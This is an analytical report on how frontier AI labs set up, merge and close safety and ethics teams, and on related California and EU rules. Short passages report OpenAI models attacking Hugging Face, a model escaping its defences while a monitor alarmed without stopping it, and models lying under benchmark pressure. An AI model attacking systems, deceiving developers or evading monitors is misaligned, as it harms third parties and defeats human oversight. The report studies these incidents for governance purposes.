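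Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, called that summer's slowdowns a good first step in Fortune (2026), but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". His objection also applies to the November delay. An executive who can add six weeks can also cut them short, and outsiders would have no standard by which to object. Amodei seems to accept part of this, because he also asked for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. He still considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable.

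### Google DeepMind's safety group and councils

Google DeepMind has kept alignment research and testing for dangerous capabilities closer together than Anthropic has. In August 2024 its AGI Safety & Alignment group described itself as the company's main team working on existential risk from AI. One part of the group did alignment research, including interpretability and ways to supervise systems that outperform people. Another part, Frontier Safety, tested models for dangerous capabilities. The group belonged to a larger safety organisation led by the computer scientist Anca Dragan, and that organisation also trained the then-current Gemini models to behave safely. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, supported the group at executive level.

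DeepMind therefore had one person leading alignment research, danger tests and the safety training of current models two years before OpenAI's merger. Dragan was responsible only for safety, whereas Mia Glaese at OpenAI is also responsible for research.

In April 2025, the company described two councils that reviewed the work. The Responsibility and Safety Council, under the chief operating officer and the head of responsibility, compared projects with Google's published AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, which Legg led, studied the risks of much more capable systems and recommended safeguards.

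These councils can help decide whether a model is released. Under rules from 2025, Google DeepMind tests its models against "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. If a model reaches one, staff must write a safety case, and an appropriate governance body must judge the case adequate before general release. That body makes a formal decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can only make a recommendation. Google can choose which body is appropriate, though, and its members are likely to be executives with other duties. There is no well-known case of such a council refusing a release.

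DeepMind has also hired people to think about the period after AGI. In spring 2025 it advertised for a researcher to study how AGI might lead to superintelligence, whether machines could be conscious, and what would happen to the foundations of human society. In January 2026 Legg looked for an economist to lead a small team on the economy after AGI. Achiam worked on similar questions as OpenAI's chief futurist, but as long as Legg stays at DeepMind, he can probably protect such research better because he is a co-founder with a role in safety.

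### What changed when Hassabis stepped aside

On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and he still leads Alphabet's drug discovery company, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, took over daily operations.

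Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told staff that the new role would let Hassabis put "his full attention on actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that AGI felt close and that he wanted time for "the big picture", according to 9to5Google (2026). According to Nolan (2026), Hassabis had already begun to move away from daily management, and the change formalised this. If so, the company lost less than the headlines suggested.

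Hassabis's new job resembles a futurist role at the highest level, because he is to think about where AGI is going while someone else builds and releases the models. He has far more standing than Achiam had, with a Nobel Prize, a founder's reputation and a title at the parent company, but he too needs the people in charge to want his advice.

Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, who did not appoint a new chief executive. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, while Hassabis is based in London. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2026) that power was moving from London to Mountain View as a result. A Google spokesperson presented the change as an expanded role for Hassabis. The engineers' reading is still plausible, because a unit with its own chief executive can resist its parent company more easily than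 one run by a senior vice president.

Of the five questions, this change matters most for the one about launch. Before August, a DeepMind safety researcher who wanted to delay a release could hope to convince Hassabis, a chief executive who had talked about the dangers of AGI for most of his career. Now the researcher has to convince Kavukcuoglu, who runs the unit at a time when, Axios reported, Google was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Kavukcuoglu may care about safety just as much, but he is closer to the release schedule than Hassabis now is, and he answers directly to the head of a listed corporation. It is unclear whether the safety group or the councils have a new reporting line, or whether Hassabis, as chairman, can stop a release.

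### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft sells other companies' models and trains its own, so its safety staff work on both. Its AI red team, formed in 2018, attacks products before release. The Office of Responsible AI writes the internal rules, and the AI Economy Institute studies how AI spreads and affects jobs. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, set up a superintelligence team at Microsoft with the stated aim of keeping such systems under human control. He publicly advocates for that aim while also leading the people who build the models.

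Under Microsoft's February 2025 framework for its most capable models, staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. Executive officers or their delegates then accept or reject the recommendation, as OpenAI's executives do with recommendations from its specialists.

In 2025, Meta gathered its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang. Its February 2025 framework relied on reviews by researchers inside and outside the company, whose conclusions went to senior decision-makers. Meta would not release a model it rated high-risk until it had reduced the danger, and it would stop developing one it rated critical. OpenAI adopted similar limits in 2023 and later dropped them. It is unclear how Meta's reviewers fit into Wang's organisation.

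Elon Musk's company xAI instead set numerical limits for its Grok models in August 2025. The models should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test set, and lie in fewer than half the cases on a benchmark that pressures them to be dishonest. An outsider can check a number more easily than a word such as "sufficient", but a model could pass the honesty test while lying 49% of the time. xAI promised to make specific employees responsible for named risks, but did not describe a separate body that could overrule Musk. Entrepreneur reported that two of the company's co-founders left within 24 hours of each other in February 2026.

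### Why OpenAI has more closures on record

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no public record of closing one safety team after another, as OpenAI has, probably in part because their teams really are more stable. Anthropic's seven founders together still hold the controlling vote, so the people who set up its safety teams can still protect them. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such protection after its leaders resigned. If the founders are the reason for Anthropic's stability, it could end when they leave.

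A company with few or recent teams has also had less opportunity to close one. Suppose every specialist team at every lab has a 10% chance of closing in any year. A lab that has kept four teams for five years then has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of never having closed one, while a lab with three two-year-old teams has a 53% chance (0.9⁶). The second lab would look much more stable although the risk to each team was the same. The Anthropic Institute was only nine months old in December 2026, although a team can close almost that early, as Superalignment did after ten months.

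Publicity is the hardest explanation for outsiders to rule out. OpenAI announced several of its teams with ambitious promises, which journalists could check later. A company that never announces a team can close it without outsiders noticing. The careers of individual OpenAI employees also attract more attention. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) lists eight prominent people who left or announced their departure between April and August 2026. Most of them had commercial jobs, but the list also includes Chloé Bakalar, an ethicist whose exit OpenAI had not announced. If an ethicist left xAI as quietly, newspapers might never report it. *Musk v. Altman* also produced sworn testimony about the teams OpenAI closed, and no comparable trial has examined the other developers.

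The wording of an announcement also affects how many safety teams are counted as reorganised. In March 2026 Anthropic put three research teams under Clark, which The Decoder reported as the launch of a think tank. When OpenAI put its safety teams under one head in July, critics saw a loss of independence. The cases differ, because Clark does not run model research and Anthropic promised to expand the teams. But both were mergers, so any count of reorganised safety teams would have to include both.

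Counting team closures also misses changes to the rules. In February 2026, Anthropic kept its teams but gave up its promise to pause, which may have mattered more than losing a small team would have. Google DeepMind changed which executive oversees its safety staff. Meta and Microsoft have closed responsible-AI and ethics teams, so a few closures do not set OpenAI apart from every other large developer.

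Former employees are one of the better sources on each company's stability, but their silence is stronger evidence at some companies than at others. Anthropic has promised in writing not to stop them from raising safety concerns, so a lack of complaints there is some evidence that things are going well, though limited because many former employees own shares that could lose value if they complained publicly. Anthropic's stability is therefore likely but unproven, Google DeepMind's is uncertain after August, and there is too little information to judge xAI's.

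The table gives each developer's answers to the five questions. A year in brackets is the date of the company's own description, and "unclear" means that these documents and reports do not settle the question.

| Developer | Alignment research | Danger tests | Effects on society | Voice for the mission | Who can delay a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alignment team, under the head of research and safety | Leaders for each subject, under safety systems | Strategic Futures; economists | Unclear since Mission Alignment closed | Chief executive or designee; board |
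| Anthropic | Alignment and interpretability teams | Frontier Red Team; its share of pre-launch tests is unclear | Societal Impacts; Economic Research | Clark, as Head of Public Benefit | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust in some cases |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety & Alignment (2024) | Frontier Safety, in the same group (2024) | Post-AGI research (2025–26) | Hassabis, as chairman | A governance council (2025); Hassabis's power is unclear |
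| Microsoft | Superintelligence team (2025); details unclear | AI red team | AI Economy Institute | Suleyman, who also builds models | Executive officers or delegates (2025) |
| Meta | Unclear | Internal and outside researchers (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Senior decision-makers (2025) |
| xAI | Unclear | Employees responsible for each risk (2025) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; presumably Musk |

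## How a team is closed and what reasons are given

AI companies tend to close specialist teams in much the same way. The head resigns or takes another post, managers move the staff to other groups, and those groups divide up the unfinished work. The company then issues a short statement saying that the work continues, often because a reporter has already heard the news from employees.

OpenAI has closed three such teams since 2024, and the Financial Times reported a fourth closure, which OpenAI denies.

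| Team | Lifespan | Head | Staff | Who made it public | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 (10 months) | Both leaders resigned | About 25, reassigned | OpenAI, in reply to Bloomberg | Deeper integration across research |
| AGI Readiness | Start unclear; closed October 2024 | Resigned | Economists went to the chief economist, others to various teams | Its head, Miles Brundage | None for the closure itself; Brundage could have a wider impact outside |
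| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to February 2026 (16 months) | Became chief futurist | Six or seven, moved to other teams | Platformer | Routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness (disputed) | October 2023 to July 2026 (33 months) | Moved to research on self-improving AI | Apparently all kept their jobs, under separate leaders | Financial Times | Streamlining and deeper integration; denies a closure |

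AGI Readiness is unusual because its own head broke the news of its closure. Preparedness fits the usual pattern least well, because it had already continued after two heads left, and its tests went on after its reported closure. The order of events also varies. By one account, OpenAI had begun to break up Superalignment weeks before its leaders resigned, so their exit may not have caused the closure.

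### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Larger companies had closed similar teams before OpenAI did. Microsoft's case is unusually informative because someone recorded a manager's explanation to the staff.

The Ethics and Society team helped designers apply Microsoft's AI principles to products. A separate unit, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the principles, but a former employee recalled that people read them and did not know how they applied. The team made them more concrete, for example by designing a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined how a product might cause harm. At its largest, in 2020, the team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers.

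Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in October 2022. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models "into customers hands at a very high speed", according to a recording obtained for Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. He refused one employee's request to reconsider, but assured staff that the team was "evolving" and not going away, because more of its work would happen inside the product teams.

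On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned on a video call that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The cut was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 people across the company. In its public statement, Microsoft thanked the team for "trailblazing work" and said that over six years it had increased the number of people in its product teams and the Office of Responsible AI who were accountable for its principles. It gave no figure for the increase and did not mention speed, the reason Montgomery had given his staff.

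Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, and Platformer counted three groups at the company that still worked on such problems. Employees said the company had lost the link between its written principles and the design of its products. As part of that work, they had been studying the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's software. In 2022 they wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. They warned that a prompt with an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell from that artist's own work, and they proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those names. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

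If the employees are right, the team had little power over launches even before Microsoft shrank it. The closure then removed the people who wrote warning memos, so the next product team might not have been warned at all.

### Meta's two closures

Meta closed two teams in little more than a year. The first, Responsible Innovation, had about two dozen people who looked for possible harms in the company's products. A vice president had praised the team a year before it was closed (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). Meta expected most of the team's members to continue similar work elsewhere in the company but did not guarantee them jobs.

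Meta formed the second team, Responsible AI, in 2019. The team looked for problems in Meta's approach to AI, such as training data that was not diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. In its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, Meta (2023) told the British government that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Within weeks, The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta had split up the team.

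Most of the staff went to the generative AI group, which Meta had formed that February to build products, and the rest joined AI infrastructure. Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the changes would "allow us to better scale to meet our future needs", according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. He also said the staff would keep supporting responsible AI across the company. ITPro's *Meta ditching its responsible AI team doesn't bode well* quotes him as saying that Meta would still "prioritize and invest in safe and responsible AI development".

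Meta's reorganisation was gentler than Microsoft's, since nobody reported layoffs from the Responsible AI team. Its members moved closer to the products they were supposed to improve, as advocates of embedded work recommend. But Carvill did not say how much time they would still spend on responsible AI, and an engineer in a product group with a launch to prepare may have very little time for it.

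### Testing the official reasons

The explanations for these closures fall into five types, and outsiders can at least partly check each of them.

| Reason | What would have to be true | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The head left | Nobody else could lead the work | Whether the company looked for a successor; whether it replaces the heads of other teams |
| The work belongs in every team | Other teams have the skills, the time and a duty to do it | Job adverts, named officers, later publications on the subject |
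| Routine reorganisation | The company changes its other teams about as often | Closures of commercial teams; who took over each task |
| Streamlining | The old arrangement duplicated work or slowed decisions | Staff numbers and spending, for instance in stock market filings |
| Outsiders can do it better | Independent researchers have data, money and freedom, and the company still listens | What they publish, who pays them and what access they get |

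Some OpenAI teams have continued after their heads left. Safety systems got a new head in 2024 and another in 2026. Preparedness also got new heads, although one came after a gap of almost a year. Both teams did work that OpenAI needs before it can release a model. Superalignment and AGI Readiness had no place in the launch procedure, and neither got a lasting successor to its leader. Four teams are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that a leader's exit is mostly an opportunity to close a team, and that a company is more likely to take it when no product release depends on the team's work.

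It is harder for outsiders to check whether work has really spread to every team, because good work by many people can look the same as neglect. What happens to the staff provides some evidence. Microsoft moved most of its ethics team to other parts of the company in October 2022, which was consistent with Montgomery's talk of putting the work into product teams. Laying off the rest five months later was not, because those people could no longer bring their expertise to product teams.

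Some evidence supports calling OpenAI's changes routine. Twelve executives had left in 2026 by August, according to a Business Insider count cited by The Next Web, and OpenAI had shut down Sora, its video app. OpenAI was cutting commercial projects too, so it was not singling out safety. But it called the Mission Alignment change "routine" without specifying the members' new roles, which it could easily have listed if it had planned where each task would go.

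Streamlining is a plausible reason for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web also reported that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. But for Preparedness, this explanation is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that strong leaders still cover every subject. If the same people do the same tests, the company saves little money. It may cut some meetings and a layer of management, which could be worthwhile, but that layer included the one person below Saachi Jain who was responsible for all the tracked risks.

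The argument that outsiders can do the work better is a more convincing explanation of why Brundage left than of why his team closed. OpenAI could have supported his independent work and still appointed someone else to lead the team. Outsiders also can't brief the board on a confidential plan unless the company shows it to them.

A company may have several reasons at once, and its spokespeople will choose the one that sounds best. Montgomery's private explanation, that leaders wanted products out faster, is not among the public reasons for any of these closures. His recording concerns one team at one company, so it would be unfair to assume that the same motive lies behind every other statement. But it does show why the jobs staff took afterwards are better evidence than the wording of an announcement.

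### What a closure costs

The best research on the costs is based on ethics staff at technology companies, most of whom worked on products rather than on catastrophic risks. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on one researcher's interviews with 25 people and about 40 hours that the research team spent at talks, conferences and webinars. Of the people interviewed, 21 worked in or around responsible AI and four in machine learning more generally.

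Few of the ethics staff could order a change to a product. They depended on persuasion, so they had to know which engineers were sympathetic and whose opinion counted in each team. One, called Dave in the study, would find out who had the most influence before presenting his results. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. A reorganisation can destroy these contacts within a day, and staff need months to build new ones.

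Several interviewees complained about frequent reorganisations. The most detailed account came from James, a doctoral student who had three bosses during a three-month internship at a large technology company. He could not find out what his team had already tried, though knowing this might have saved him from repeating earlier projects. He thought managers were experimenting on the organisation as they would on a website, making small changes to see whether the numbers improved.

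Ali and colleagues identify three main barriers to ethics work: reorganisation, the priority of product launches, and the difficulty of measuring ethics. The evidence on reorganisation is the thinnest of the three because so much of it comes from one intern, and a permanent employee might have known whom to ask. The sample may also be unusual, since the researchers contacted more than 150 people and many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements. Product teams also found the reorganisations stressful, which supports companies' claims that they are routine.

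Even so, the same reorganisation can hurt an adviser more than an engineer. An engineer who gets a new boss still has the code and the authority to change it, while an adviser whose influence rests on personal relationships may have to rebuild them. This is probably the main harm to roles such as Mission Alignment, which had no formal powers.

The study's researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replied, and only one had. Six acquaintances cannot represent an industry, but if a company spreads ethics work across its staff, product managers who have not heard of the specialists are unlikely to know what work they are supposed to take over when the specialists leave.

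*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a later interview study covering eight companies, encountered the same instability. Its researchers considered the teams "organizationally precarious" and turnover high, so they recruited people who had left the field within the previous three years as well as those still working in it.

### Counting the people who left

A closure can also drive away people who would have stayed with their old team. In August 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 people to about 16. That would be a loss of nearly half within months.

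Both figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. He had resigned in April, so he must have relied on other people for what happened in the next four months. He was also a committed critic who had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, at a cost he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth. His criticism makes him partisan, but his refusal to sign suggests that he meant what he said. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record but gave no figures of its own.

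Published names make Kokotajlo's figure of 14 departures credible. Goldman lists ten people who had left, including Superalignment's two leaders. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which summarised an earlier Vox report, lists five more, including Kokotajlo. The total of 15 is close to his figure, given that he was using round numbers. The starting figure of 30 has no second source, and the percentage depends on it. If 50 people had been working on AGI safety, 14 departures would be 28%.

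The count also does not show that people left because Superalignment closed. All five of the additional people had gone by then, and OpenAI had dismissed two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Kokotajlo described the rest as "people sort of individually giving up" but could not speak for everyone's reasons. Nobody has compared the count with normal turnover at OpenAI or with departures from its commercial teams. It leaves out what happened to those who stayed, some of whom moved to teams where they could do similar work.

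For Superalignment, who left matters more than the percentage. Izmailov and Collin Burns, the first two names on its main paper, both left OpenAI, as did Jan Hendrik Kirchner. Kirchner and Jan Leike later continued the work at Anthropic, so their knowledge stayed in the field but moved to a competitor of OpenAI.

### California's rules

Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an assessment of every new product and sent sensitive cases to a committee. Such rules can survive a change of staff because they do not depend on anyone's contacts. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, a policy brief based on the study, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) argued that governments could strengthen these rules with legal standards and protection for whistleblowers.

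California has since done some of this for frontier labs through SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The act (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) places its duties on the company, so they remain when a team closes.

| Duty | What a closure could still change |
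|---|---|
| Publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it | The company can rewrite it, but must publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |
| Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model | Less experienced people may do the assessments |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nobody may have an overview of all the risks |
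| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Staff may be slower to recognise an incident |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risks or compliance with the framework | Nothing |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | People who move to other work may lose some protection |

The law does not require a developer to have a safety team, appoint someone to lead one or fund a set number of staff. The framework must describe "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out, and a committee or a group of separate managers could be enough. But a developer must follow its own framework. If the framework gives a task to a named officer and the developer abolishes the post without reassigning the task, it may break the law. A team is therefore harder to close quietly if the framework mentions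 it.

Of OpenAI's four cases, only Preparedness clearly benefits from this. Superalignment and AGI Readiness closed before the law took effect, and Mission Alignment had no known role in managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still listed a Head of Preparedness in May 2026, but only as one of the officers who may propose amendments, so leaving that post empty may not breach anything.

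The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The Next Web put OpenAI's annual revenue rate at more than $40 billion in August 2026, so the company takes in that amount in about 13 minutes. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine.

Closures matter most for the whistleblower rules. SB 53 protects a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed this group. A tester on a preparedness team would almost certainly qualify. If the company closes the team and the tester starts writing product code, that protection may end, even though the tester still knows where the problems are. California's general labour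 law would still protect an employee who reports a violation of SB 53, but the tester could lose protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and the right to use an anonymous internal channel that must provide monthly updates.

The law has another gap. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI had originally opposed the law but asked the state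 in August to strengthen it.

On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent checks. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) explains that the audits they cover examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore ask who took over a closed team's duties and whether that person has done them. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*. His office announced the next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November, so these rules are still being developed.

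*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail in company frameworks among the main choices California still has to make. That choice will directly affect team closures, because a framework that only promises "appropriate oversight" leaves a company free to reorganise as it likes, while one that assigns each test to a post gives the state something to check. The report's contributors included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Dean Ball, who have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI.

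New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and New York amended its version in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Congress could replace all three by passing a draft bill that would turn the states' approach into a single national framework and override other state laws, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

### The European code

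European Union law deals more closely with how a company organises its staff. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, whose safety chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

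Besides writing a safety framework, signatories to the code promise to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the company. They must give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. California's law has no such requirement. The code would not have guaranteed Superalignment its 20% of computing power, because it concerns the risks of models a company is developing or selling and sets no fixed share. But a signatory that assigned a closed team's duties to a manager with no time or computing budget would struggle to show that it had kept its promise.

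The code also describes a sufficient arrangement, in which executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates, and at least one other executive, who runs neither, supports and monitors how they manage those risks. Under this arrangement, a company could move safety staff into research, as OpenAI did in July 2026, but it would still need an executive outside research and products to monitor its risk management. Mia Glaese and Mark Chen could not fill that role, because both are in charge of research. OpenAI may have given the role to someone else or may comply in another way.

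The European Commission was due to gain its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can then demand information, get access to a model or order its recall. A regulator with those powers can ask a company to name the person who now does a closed team's work. Journalists have often failed to get that name from a spokesperson.

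## What outside observers conclude

When a company will not name who took over a closed team's work, outsiders have to infer what happened from who left, what they wrote afterwards and how the company treated its next models. Observers of OpenAI have drawn four main conclusions, and many hold more than one.

| Reading | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safety has given way to products and the planned share sale | Safety teams lose resources, close more often than other teams and fail to stop risky launches |
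| The changes are ordinary management | Commercial teams change just as often, and someone takes over each task |
| Some roles were symbolic from the start | Closing a team makes little difference to launches, and new titles appear as easily as old ones vanish |
| People leave because they can do more outside | Leavers continue similar work elsewhere and have little to say against the company |

### Safety has given way to products

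When OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024, Lawfare, a site about law and national security, concluded that the company was probably "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". It contrasted the amount of computing power OpenAI had pledged to the team with how quickly the company dissolved it after its leaders resigned. The Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, interpreted Jan Leike's complaint about "shiny products" the same way. Later reports that the team never got most of the promised computing power strengthened this case.

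OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 fits this reading less well. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at a commercial cost. In September Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a sensational but detailed Chinese article. He wrote on joining that the rapid acceleration of AI could soon cause a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. A company that only wanted to keep such warnings quiet would probably not have accepted him on the committee that reviews its launches.

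The share sale is a weak explanation for the closures of 2024, when it was still far off. It could explain more of the changes in 2026, but a listing does not force a lab to hurry. Anthropic, for example, announced a delay to its next model eleven days after going public.

Steven Adler blames competition more than any one company. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that when he announced his departure from OpenAI, he argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible has to speed up because others can cut corners to catch up. If he is right, other labs should have similar trouble, and to some extent they do. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026. But competition does not explain why so many of the known team closures happened at OpenAI.

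### Ordinary management

Few independent observers have defended OpenAI's reorganisations under their own names. Most of the defence comes from the company's executives, especially Greg Brockman, who presents the summer 2026 departures as a change in corporate focus. A source told Axios that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode", meeting more customers and teams than ever.

The commercial departures are the best evidence for this view. Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, stayed less than a year, as did Chloé Bakalar, the ethics lead. Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, left in July after medical leave, and the former chief operating officer announced in August that he was leaving.

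However, OpenAI was again quicker to replace people whose work it needs to release or sell a model. When Dresser's departure became public, OpenAI already had a successor, Dali Rajic from the cybersecurity company Wiz. It has not announced a new ethics lead or chief futurist.

### Symbolic roles

The essayist 波波夫 writes that ethics officers have prestige but no real power. Mission Alignment fits this description fairly well. It had no known power over launches, and nobody has identified a product decision that changed after the team closed.

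The same view does not hold for much of the other work, such as the external red teaming and system cards that Miles Brundage's teams helped to establish. Even an empty promise can have some value once it is public, because journalists can check it, as they did with the 20% of compute promised to Superalignment.

### More useful outside

Brundage made this argument for himself in 2024, and Achiam partly repeated it when he said he could pursue the same mission outside a frontier lab. Both men left on good terms. Brundage, Adler and the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo have continued to write or speak about AI safety as outsiders.

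Other departures fit this explanation less well. Leike went to a competing lab, where he could continue to align frontier models. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, planned to become "invisible" and study poetry, Tech Brew reported. As in Brundage's case, the attraction of outside work explains why a leader leaves better than it explains why the lab then closes the team.

### How much a closure should change an observer's mind

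Each reading makes some events more likely than others, so an observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how far to change a belief. The rule compares how likely an event is if the belief is true with how likely it is if the belief is false. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has downgraded safety. Suppose also that a lab that has done so has a 60% chance of closing a particular safety team within three years, while any other lab has a 30% chance, because teams also close for innocent reasons. Out of 100 such labs, 30 would have downgraded safety, and 18 of those would close the team. Of the other 70, 21 would close it too. So if the team closes, the chance that the lab has downgraded safety is 18 ÷ (18 + 21), or 46%. The observer should be more worried, but it is still slightly more likely that the lab has not downgraded safety.

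OpenAI has closed three such teams, not counting Preparedness. In this example, a closure is twice as likely at a lab that has downgraded safety as at one that hasn't. If the three closures count as independent evidence, each one doubles the odds that OpenAI has downgraded safety. Those odds start at 3 to 7 and rise to 24 to 7, a probability of 77%.

That calculation wrongly treats the closures as independent. The same executives made all three, and they have long preferred to put specialists inside larger groups. The first closure shows an observer that this management closes specialist teams, so the observer should then expect more closures whatever the motive. If each further closure is 90% likely at a lab that has downgraded safety and 75% likely at one that hasn't, each one multiplies the odds of a downgrade by only 1.2, and the final probability is 55%.

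| What the observer has seen | Chance that the lab has downgraded safety |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| One closure | 46% |
| Three closures, counted as independent | 77% |
| Three closures with partly shared causes | 55% |
| Three closures with one common cause | 46% |
| Three closures with partly shared causes, then a cancelled launch | 38% |

The last row assumes that a lab which had downgraded safety would be half as likely to cancel the launch of a model that failed its safety tests. One such cancellation can therefore outweigh two further closures, because it is a different kind of evidence.

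Some departures should not change the estimated odds that OpenAI had lost interest in safety. Aaronson explained in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave to work on Superalignment was due to end in the summer of 2024 anyway, so his departure was equally likely either way. Resignations can also have shared causes, since colleagues discuss the same incidents and read one another's farewell letters.

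### David Robinson's essay

Observers can learn more from a detailed explanation by someone who knew the work than from another name on a list of departures. On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* by David Robinson, who had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

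Robinson is not a programmer. His team learned from the engineers what a model could do and what might go wrong, then explained it to the public. Josh Marshall, who describes this role in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026), finds him unusually credible because he came from neither Silicon Valley nor the circles that had long warned of human extinction. Robinson joined in 2023, sceptical of both the industry's hopes and its worst fears. After three years he could no longer rule out that the arguments about catastrophe were right. Marshall cautions, however, that anyone who works somewhere that long may absorb its assumptions, for instance about what counts as intelligence.

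In the essay, Robinson criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He accepted that OpenAI had thrived on this method, but wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

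Robinson's main example was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI strengthened its security afterwards, but another model got past its defences in September. According to 新智元, the monitoring software raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and someone stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute limit OpenAI had announced for Astra applied here, staff took five times as long as allowed. Robinson did not treat the problem as OpenAI's alone, and mentioned that Anthropic had once switched off some of its own safeguards by mistake.

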